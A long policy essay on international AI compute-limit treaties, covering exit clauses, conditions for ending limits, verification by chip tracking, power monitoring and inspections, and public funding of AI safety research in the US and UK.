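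The "extraordinary events" condition did little to hold countries back, because the country that wanted to leave decided which events qualified. When the US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", and the US did not need any court or council to agree.

A notice period can also give little warning if a state can suspend its notice and resume it later. North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. A treaty can prevent this by requiring a full new notice period after any suspension.

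A government might stop complying with a treaty instead of formally withdrawing. Russia stopped taking part in New START although the treaty had no suspension clause, and the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention while remaining a member. Making exit harder can therefore encourage countries to cheat. If a treaty has no exit clause, Finke explains, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

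The MIRI draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. That would make departure much less dangerous, but a country angry enough to leave is unlikely to give up its data centres. Finke recommends four months' notice, about the time the fastest builder has taken to complete a frontier data centre. The parties could then respond before an outsider's new facility overtook them. Short notice would also help a party that had secretly prepared its own facility, so four months is safer when outsiders pose the greater threat, and a longer period is safer when members do.

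### How a limit should end

Finke argues that a treaty should make a limit more likely to end because it has served its purpose and less likely to collapse because one country leaves early. None of the treaties Finke surveyed has criteria for ending once its aim is met. Arms treaties could do without them, since a cap on missiles can stay useful indefinitely. But a compute cap is only an indirect way to limit the dangers that worry governments. If researchers learned to build powerful AI safely, the cap would block useful work for no benefit.

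Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit by how accurately they track risk, how much freedom they leave governments, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether past treaties have used them successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first. A fixed date is easy to verify but bears no relation to risk. Progress in safety research and society's preparations is the most accurate measure, though experts may disagree about it. A period without AI incidents is easy to measure, but somebody who wanted the limit to continue could cause an incident, and today's systems may be a poor guide to stronger ones.

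No condition does well on every test, so Finke would postpone the choice. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Finke bases this plan on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research and led to the binding Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would instead apply limits from the start, because AI is advancing much faster than ozone depletion did.

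If efficiency tripled every year, the permitted compute would be 243 times as effective by the end of those five years, so the organisation would need power to lower the cap or restrict research in the meantime. A government that wanted the limit to end could also refuse every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire.

Alexander also argues for planning an end to the agreement because such agreements may not last. New START has expired, and the US left the nuclear deal with Iran after only a few years. Over time, secret AI projects could also progress, and the hardware needed for a dangerous model might become common. Plan A is therefore meant to finish its work within a decade or two. The US and China would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on safety. Scher and colleagues think early systems of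 this kind might be neither trustworthy nor able to solve the problem, and their draft has no end date.

### A ban that lifts, or a limit that starts

If tests left real doubt about whether people could control the next generation of models, the MIRI draft would keep a ban in place until the doubt was resolved. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let development continue until institutes found the risk unacceptable.

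Under the MIRI draft, the US and China would both have to agree before the ban could be lifted. The evidence for lifting it might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. But experts would have to judge methods for superintelligence without having tested them on a superintelligence. Finke describes how hard even a narrower judgement can be. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got past one system's safeguards on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Experts asked about the safeguards after the first round could easily have been too confident.

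A country that was behind could gain by stalling, since it could build up its own chip industry and expertise while the ban held back the leader. It could keep asking for more evidence, and few people could prove that it was acting in bad faith. The leader would have the opposite incentive, to accept weak evidence and resume early.

If a limit started at a threshold, institutes would examine actual models, which would give them more evidence. But the UK institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe, and developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A government whose company had the most advanced model could gain by disputing the tests or delaying access, because training would continue meanwhile.

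Voting rules make the starting position even more important. If two governments must both agree to a change, and each has an independent 50% chance of accepting the evidence at a yearly review, the chance of a change in any year is 25% and the average wait is four years. With five governments, the average wait is 32 years, which means decades without permission to proceed under a ban and could mean decades without a pause under the conditional treaty.

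A clause can reduce the gain from stalling on either side. The periods below are illustrative:

> **Suspension of dangerous training**
>
> (1) If institutes from two parties report that a model in development meets a danger criterion in Annex A, the party where the developer trains it must stop the training within 72 hours.
>
> (2) An expert panel must decide within 90 days whether the model meets the criterion. Experts from the developer's country or the reporting countries may not vote.
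>
> (3) If the panel does not decide in time, the stop ends, unless the developer or its government has withheld evidence the panel needs. In that case, the stop continues until 30 days after they provide it.
>
> (4) If the panel confirms the danger, it must review the stop every six months and end it when the developer passes the safety tests in Annex B.

Paragraph (3) prevents a rival from extending a stop by blocking a decision, and prevents a developer from escaping one by hiding evidence. The MIRI draft has a similar rule, under which withholding data is a reason to refuse a training run. Under this clause, a false alarm could delay a cooperative developer by at most about three months, similar to the wait in Amodei's November plan.

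Two allied governments could still use the clause to harass a competitor, so the panel should be able to suspend the reporting rights of an institute that repeatedly raises unfounded alarms. The US and China might also refuse to let experts from other countries decide. If they insisted on a veto, the treaty would at least need to specify what happens when they disagree.

### Objections

The most obvious drawback of the MIRI draft is the loss of benefits from new models. Developers could keep running existing frontier models but could not train new general-purpose ones at the same scale. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Governments that think the danger is much smaller will decide differently, and they would lose fewer benefits under a conditional limit if the danger never appeared.

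Plan A assumes that enormous growth would continue during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. If those forecasts are wrong, the slowdown could sacrifice much more growth relative to what remains. Alexander also acknowledges that delay is dangerous because AI might help prevent pandemics or nuclear war. That is a reason to review the limit regularly and exempt narrow medical systems.

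A treaty body with power over AI might become dangerous. The MIRI draft would require tracking chips and researchers, and would give two governments control over a technology that everyone else uses. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That is a reason to prevent such a concentration of power, but it does not justify every power in the draft. Narrowing the body's powers, publishing its decisions and giving other countries a vote would reduce the risk while keeping the limit on AI development.

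According to the critic of Plan A, the plan would allow full privacy for AI running on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without it. If the world used both allowances fully, about one-millionth of that computing power would be fully private. A Plan A author replied that the deal could still work with a much larger private share. Negotiators should write a larger share into the treaty, along with a penalty for governments that spy on users, because a promise outside the text would be easy to drop.

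Countries may also refuse to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and obtained nuclear weapons. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China's leaders might understand the risks and still prefer a less capable AI industry under their own control to a consortium that exposed sensitive research. The critic of Plan A doubts that China expects to lose the race at all. Kokotajlo's group replies that a country falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the US would have a reason to sign if China caught up. But neither country would have that reason if both expected to win.

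Benefits and trade restrictions can persuade smaller countries to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol restricted its members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for alternatives. An AI treaty could similarly offer its members chips and access to models, but China would join only if it could reach a bargain with the US that it found worthwhile.

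Some strategists think deterrence could make a treaty unnecessary. If a country seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at worst, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, each country would hold back. The theory is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It appeals because countries wouldn't have to negotiate a treaty or trust an international body.

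But nuclear deterrence depends on clear signals, such as a missile launch detected by radar. As the critic of Plan A points out, the sign of dangerous AI progress might be a disputed expert judgement. A government could attack because of a false alarm, or use AI as an excuse to damage a rival's economy. Past sabotage has bought time without settling the underlying dispute. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran continued its programme, and Israel and the US bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Attacking data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous.

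Deterrence and a treaty can work together, as they do in Plan A and the MIRI draft. The threat of a response gives countries a reason to comply, while the treaty sets an agreed limit and lets countries explain a suspicious training run before anyone attacks. A compute limit is useful despite its faults, because two rivals can agree more easily on whether a run exceeded 10^24 operations than on whether the resulting model is about to escape control.

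## Checking that countries keep an agreement

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For a limit on AI training, it mostly means tracking chips. A large training run needs thousands of them and a lot of electricity, whereas code and data take up little space and are easy to hide. No country has built a verification system for AI, and engineers have yet to develop or properly test much of the technology.

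*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Is a declared site doing the work its owner describes? Does that work follow the rules? Is the site also doing undeclared work? Does the country have other sites that it has not declared? A country that wants to cheat will do so in whichever way inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of cheating at declared sites but find only 20% of hidden sites, a country that cheats carefully will use a hidden site and face about a 20% chance of being caught.

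Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually help to answer all four questions.

| Layer | What inspectors would use | Main weakness | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records that a chip makes of its own work | Researchers have often broken such features | Not against a determined state |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware | No |
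| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Small violations disappear in the margin of error | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Yes |
| Interviews | Staff members' answers, checked for inconsistencies | People can lie | Yes |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries may not believe the findings | Yes |

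These layers are meant for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations would be harder to verify, because a much smaller project could exceed it.

### Declaring sites and counting chips

In the first step, each country gives the others a list of its large computing sites, with the location, owner and number of chips at each. A list isn't enough to expose violations, but it gives inspectors claims to check, and any large site missing from it is a violation, whatever the site is used for. Governments could exchange lists today. An enemy could use a list to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the US and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

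Inspectors then compare the number of chips at declared sites with the number that factories have made. New chips are fairly easy to follow, since few companies make them and only three make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Chips already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI had also identified the buildings that held 15% of the total, in a search limited to large sites.

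Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing could cut the number of chips unaccounted for to around a million. That would still be enough for 1,000 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each. Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missed, because nobody keeps honest records of them. A chip register would also contain commercial secrets, such as how fast a company is expanding, so inspectors would have to keep it confidential.

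### Checking what declared sites run

A developer may break the rules even at a site inspectors know about. To check, inspectors need evidence of the work done there, but a developer's model weights, data and training code are its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a secure computing cluster that both sides help to guard. Inspectors would provide the machines and use them to rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run. The developer would control what information left the building, ideally little more than a pass or a fail. Power meters at the original site would show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done.

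This would catch a large false declaration but could miss a small secret run that falls within the measurement error. A dishonest developer might also invent records that pass the test. Chips could instead use built-in technology to report on themselves, but this is not secure enough yet. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

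Newer research looks for methods that need less equipment or less access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors could compare the raw record with a declaration. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) deals with customers who stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a training run across chips rented from several cloud companies. Catching them depends on each company recognising training among its customers' other work.

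Inspectors could visit declared sites now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. If nobody trusts the monitoring, a country can switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This reveals no secrets, but the country cannot use the chips.

### Looking for hidden sites

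Satellites can find most large data centres from their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts. One automated system that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above that size in its test images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Even large sites may escape notice if their owners conceal them.

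Electricity records could reveal smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, a power company used its meters to cut electricity theft by more than 80%. Cannabis growers were responsible for much of that theft.

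A careful cheat would therefore hide the chips inside a business that already uses far more power than they do. Parshall counts about 235,000 sites in the US that use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The table shows how many random visits a year inspectors would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one of a project's clusters within two years. Its last row applies Parshall's method to the limit in the MIRI draft.

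| Size of the hidden training run | 16-chip clusters needed | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^24 | 2 | About 91,000 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A lower limit is harder to enforce because a banned run needs fewer hidden clusters. This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, which exempts 16-chip clusters from monitoring.

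Parshall assumes that the electricity data have not been falsified, that the clusters draw power from the grid, and that inspectors always recognise a cluster when they visit one. The first assumption is reasonable when a government checks its own companies, but much weaker when it checks a rival government that controls the meters. Power records also reveal how ordinary businesses operate, and inspectors would mostly visit businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

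A hidden site can be useful without training a whole model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could do banned research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a larger run at a declared site. Inspectors reviewing the larger run might notice undeclared methods. If the results stayed on small clusters, inspectors would have to monitor nearly all small clusters too.

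### Protecting people who report breaches

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation, including an attempt to fool the sensors or swap chips before an inspection. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, not counting most of the people who build and maintain the data centres.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of what their employer has told inspectors, so that they can recognise a lie. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for a government to silence staff, and anonymous channels and rewards would encourage reports. Limiting questions to breaches of the agreement would protect other secrets.

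Such programmes could start soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. It is less certain how well they would work, because a state could give secret work to a few people it watches closely, and reporting to foreign inspectors may look like treason in any country. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

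Many governments also lack simpler channels for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for this. The report also calls for countries to coordinate verification. Because the conference is based in Beijing and Huawei and Alibaba Cloud contributed to the report, this suggests that verification is open for discussion in China, though the report does not commit China's government to accepting inspectors.

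### A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips

If a company hid 1,000 H100 chips, which cost about $30 million, it could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 29 days and a run of 10^26 in about 8 years. This assumes each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of its rated speed.

More chips shorten the run in proportion. With 10,000 chips, the company would need 3 days for 10^24 operations and about 9 months for 10^26, but satellites would have a good chance of spotting the site. Parshall assumes lower-precision arithmetic, which could halve all these times.

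Better training methods shorten the run too. The table shows this for a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, and assumes the sixfold yearly gain from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The last column shows how often inspectors would have to visit the building, at random times, to have a 95% chance of arriving during the run.

| Start of training | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Average time between visits |
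|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years |
| In 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 16 months | 5 months |
| In 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 80 days | 27 days |
| In 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days | 4 days |

The last column is calculated from the chance that at least one random inspection falls within a run. If inspectors make an average of v random visits in the time a run takes, that chance is 1 − exp(−v), which reaches 95% when v is about 3. This cluster could break a limit of 10^24 in 29 days, so inspectors would need to visit about every 10 days on average. Fixed monthly visits would not work, because the company could start a run just after one visit and finish before the next.

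Progress in methods also gives the company a reason to wait. A run that started now would finish in 8 years. If the company waited 18 months for better methods, it could train for less than 7 months and reach the same capability about two years from now. Inspectors should therefore still worry about a hidden cluster that looks too small today. The calculation assumes that the company learns of the new methods. If research restrictions cut the yearly gain to 50%, as Parshall assumes for a regime like MIRI's, the longest run worth starting lasts about two years, which is why Parshall sets a two-year target.

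Yearly inspections could therefore suit a limit of 10^26 for now, but not one of 10^24. Cameras and power meters that record continuously would be more practical for the lower limit. Making it a violation just to own an undeclared cluster would also help, because inspectors who found chips before training began could then act.

### What carries over from nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long scheduled inspections in a similar way, by how quickly a country could turn material into a weapon. Its traditional goal is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the goal is a year.

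Most of the IAEA's methods have an equivalent for AI: declarations, accounts of material, visits, cameras and satellite images. The agency has never guaranteed that it will detect every violation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites IAEA assessments that put the chance of detection at about 90%.

Nuclear history also shows the danger of watching only declared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed a secret weapons programme. Governments later agreed to give the IAEA wider access. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not an inspector, publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz.

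Inspectors can remove a country's plutonium, but a country that hands over an AI model's weights could keep a copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Finding a banned model after it has been trained may therefore be too late, whereas finding stolen plutonium late can still prevent a bomb.

Chips also have many more civilian uses than weapons material. An undeclared stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious wherever it turns up because the material has few civilian uses, but the same AI chip can run a customer service chatbot or train a dangerous model. Inspectors have to examine the computation to tell which, and that could expose commercial secrets. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later, while training leaves nothing similar on a chip.

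AI limits are also harder to check than nuclear ones because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls sixfold a year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen at that rate. AI inspectors have one advantage, since nobody can yet make advanced AI chips in a hidden factory.

### How much detection is enough

Critics of an AI treaty can fairly say that verification will never be perfect. But an agreement only needs enough of it to make cheating a bad bet. Parshall gives a standard condition, in which a country gains by cheating only if

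chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

The gain is how much more a country gets by cheating successfully than by keeping the agreement, and the penalty is what it loses if the others catch it. When the two are equal, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If the penalty is three times the gain, a 25% chance is enough. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be 90%. These figures are lower than those for the testing agreement discussed earlier, where a cheat kept its gain even when caught. Here the others catch the cheat early enough to take the gain away, so the percentages don't include later discoveries.

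Several weak methods of detecting violations can be strong in combination. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they have a 66% chance. In practice the chance would be lower because the methods share weaknesses, such as a small and loyal team defeating both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

If a government believes that winning the AI race would give it lasting control over its rivals, the gain looks so large that no realistic chance of being caught would deter it. A government may also cheat because it underestimates the chance that inspectors will catch it.

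### Why the time to respond shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this balance changes during a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research. Both keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. Quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed of research, so each country's potential research speed doubles every year.

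If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it takes 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because most of its earlier progress came from learning what the leader had done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If it restarts after a year, it takes 8.6 months, and if it restarts after two years, it takes 5.7. The gap between the two countries' models is still the same after two years, but the leader has less than half as much time to notice and respond as it had on the first day.

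How much monitoring the countries need depends on the payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the cheating is caught in time, both countries race and the cheater gets 1.0. A country therefore gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

Monitoring that makes an average of m discoveries a month has a 1 − exp(−m × w) chance of catching a cheat within w months. A 32% chance of catching one within 12 months requires an m of 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. For the same chance within 5.7 months, m must be 0.067. Each country loses 27 × m by monitoring and gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will accept an m above 0.056. That is enough only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so the agreement stops being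 worthwhile in month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Never works |

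Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these months are not a forecast. The model has no false alarms. It gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader, and if that period also shrinks, cooperation ends in month 12.4. It treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in Gan's simulation the leader would still reach the most advanced level first. The result also depends on how dangerous AI development is assumed to be. When Gan replaces the payoff table's risks with those of a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would be too afraid of a race to restart development.

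Relying on a 32% chance of detection to deter cheating would also leave a determined cheat with a 68% chance of success. Reducing the cheat's chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, and each country would then pay about 5.2 for an agreement worth 1.5.

The direction of the result is more dependable than the dates. As long as countries keep adding chips, a secret project gets faster every month, and an inspection schedule that was adequate at first will become too slow. Negotiators could schedule inspections more often each year, or limit new chips as well as training. In Gan's model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing. Plan A's five-year pause would need measures like these because it is longer than any period in the table.

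### How governments could lose the option

Some governments may not want to limit AI now but may want to later. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that by then it could be too late. Barnett works at MIRI and has in mind a system like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

The argument depends on training being easier to detect than running a finished model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding, but running it takes only a few. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or help build one that would, governments would have to watch very small clusters everywhere. They could not rely on the developer's promise to delete the model, because nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

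Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could undo them. Better algorithms and the training or release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. The spread of untracked chips, society's dependence on AI, and methods for training across many small sites are difficult to reverse. A refusal to accept inspectors is reversible, since governments can change their minds.

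Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top of that range, a capability that would take the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips 8 years to reach if it started now could take it 48 days if it started a year later.

Barnett wants governments to locate existing chips and require new ones to report where they are. Barnett also wants governments to keep chipmaking concentrated, fund research on monitoring, and start exchanging information about data centres with China. Barnett calls the costs today relatively small. That seems right for research and record-keeping, but it is less convincing for the proposal to limit small buyers' chip purchases and have them rent computing power instead. This would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few cloud companies.

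The conclusion follows only if dangerous models first appear on large clusters and governments want to be nearly certain that nobody is training one. Barnett accepts that much of this monitoring would matter less to a government content with liability law and companies' own reports. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and Barnett treats that as a reason to act early. But the same reasoning would apply in any year, so a government cannot use it to judge how urgent the matter is.

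Baker and colleagues expect less of verification. They doubt it can hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and think its purpose is to give societies time to prepare defences before the capability spreads. They also think verification could be useful without a treaty. If the US could check how foreign buyers used its chips, it could stop particular military uses instead of restricting sales to whole countries.

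## Working out how much public money safety research needs

Much of the technology for verifying compliance with an AI agreement does not exist yet, and the tests behind national rules are unreliable. Both problems require research, and lawmakers have little idea what it should cost. In June 2026 the House Science Committee considered a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, the US testing centre. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal. Roll Call reports that he acknowledged nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed.

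### Why governments should pay at all

A company that pays for safety research keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but no single developer would pay for it, because its competitors could read the paper and use the method for free. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers, and they are common for algorithms, which are easy to copy. The developer also has to spend the whole $10 million before it knows whether the method works.

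Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research for these reasons, and calls public grants "essential". Companies do pay for safety work that improves their products, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts, which would win customers. But preventing a catastrophe that may never happen wins few customers, and a start-up that is losing money has more reason to worry about falling behind.

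Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should have higher priority. Fewer said "much more" when the question's examples included biased decisions by AI, and Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. The survey is good evidence that experts want more of this research, but the question did not cover who should pay or how much.

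Regulators also need evidence from people the developers don't pay, because a developer gains from a reassuring result. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. Independent research can shorten the wait for that proof. Some tests also require classified information about weapons, which a government cannot readily give to a company or a charity.

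These arguments are strongest for public funding of work on rare catastrophes, independent testing and methods for checking compliance with treaties, since no company can expect to profit much from these. They do not support public funding for everything that companies call safety.

### Making developers pay

Taxpayers may ask why they should pay to make other people's products safe. Governments already charge some industries for the cost of supervising them. Fees from drug and device companies cover almost half of the US Food and Drug Administration's budget, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it licenses. New York's RAISE Act will charge large AI developers to fund the office that supervises them.

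Even a low levy could pay for much more than that. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). A 1% levy on those expenses would raise $120 million from one company, six times the yearly amount in Obernolte's bill.

The main danger of funding an agency entirely through a levy on frontier developers is that it would depend on only about five companies. It would lose a large part of its budget if one of them moved abroad or persuaded lawmakers to cut the rate. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the rate in law, paying the proceeds into the general budget and funding the agency from there, but the agency would then have to compete with other programmes for money every year.

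Trout prefers a law requiring frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through one insurer that they owned together. Their premiums would fund shared safety research, and none could benefit without contributing. The US nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators founded an institute that inspects plants and does research. Operators must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's own insurer, and its inspection results affect their premiums.

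Trout concedes that an insurer would have little reason to fund new ways of building AI that did not affect its customers' existing products. Governments would still have to pay for that work. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, though the company did not fund the research.

Some developers already contribute voluntarily. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a grant programme set up by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). That was about a fifth of the £27 million total reported in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. But a company can stop giving at any time, so a government cannot rely on donations to fund a testing programme. A levy is a sensible way to pay for testing the companies' own models, while general taxation is better suited to research that no current product needs.

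### What governments have committed

In the US, an authorisation is a law that permits a programme to receive money, and an appropriation is the law that provides it. News reports often mix the two together, along with proposals that have not become law.

| Money | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | Not settled | Temporary funding until 11 December |
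| CAISI, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation in a bill that has passed a House committee |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Announced as part of the October 2026 budget |

The US fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October without a full budget. The temporary measure that has funded the government since then expires on 11 December, as Irene Ngun explains in the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). Such measures usually continue the previous year's rate of spending. At that rate CAISI could spend about $2 million in the first 72 days of the year, which makes it hard to hire anyone on the promise of a larger budget.

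The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on 12 November, including the one that covers the Commerce Department. That bill is a committee draft and has no legal force. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for AI research at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The draft provides $81.1 billion in all, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Cost is a weak objection to a larger centre, since $100 million for CAISI would be about 0.12% of that total.

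For university researchers, the National Science Foundation's (NSF) budget may matter more than CAISI's. The president asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee $8.83 billion. The difference between the president's figure and the Senate committee's is nearly 500 times what CAISI could spend in 2026. Ngun also describes growing concern in Congress that agencies have not spent money it had already appropriated, so researchers may not receive funding even after Congress approves it.

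Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the UK government outlined its plans on 23 October, five days before the budget. The UK figure needs similar care, because headlines gave the whole package as about £600 million and only about a fifth of that, £120 million, is for the institute. Another £165 million is for a laboratory that detects biological threats and for countermeasures against pathogens, and £130 million is for cyber defence. At least £123 million has no clear connection to safety, including a £60 million investment fund for robotics and manufacturing companies and £30 million for regional mayors to support local AI work.

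How long the money has to last also matters. The institute's £120 million (about $161 million) would pay for a large expansion if the institute spent it in a year, but over four years it comes to only £30 million a year.

Figures for other governments mostly date from when their institutes started and cover different things, so ranking countries by them would be misleading. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, or C$10 million a year. Singapore's institute grew out of a university research centre that had S$50 million of public funding. The EU AI Office started with about €46.5 million, but it also promotes AI and enforces the EU's AI law. Japan's institute sits inside an existing technology agency, and China's association draws on universities and research institutes, so their costs are hard to separate from those of these organisations.

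### A share of AI research spending

In October 2023, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 repeated the one-third figure. That September, participants at a Venice meeting in the same series proposed global funds for safety and verification research. They wanted the funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research but gave no exact figure.

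Funding set as a share of some total is easy to explain, grows with the industry, and requires no forecast of what researchers will need. The difficulty is deciding which total to use.

UKRI, the UK's public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, or £400 million a year. One third of the annual amount would be about £133 million. But UKRI's plans already include "explainable" AI and systems that keep a person involved in decisions. Officials could count both as safety research and get much closer to the one-third target without funding any new work.

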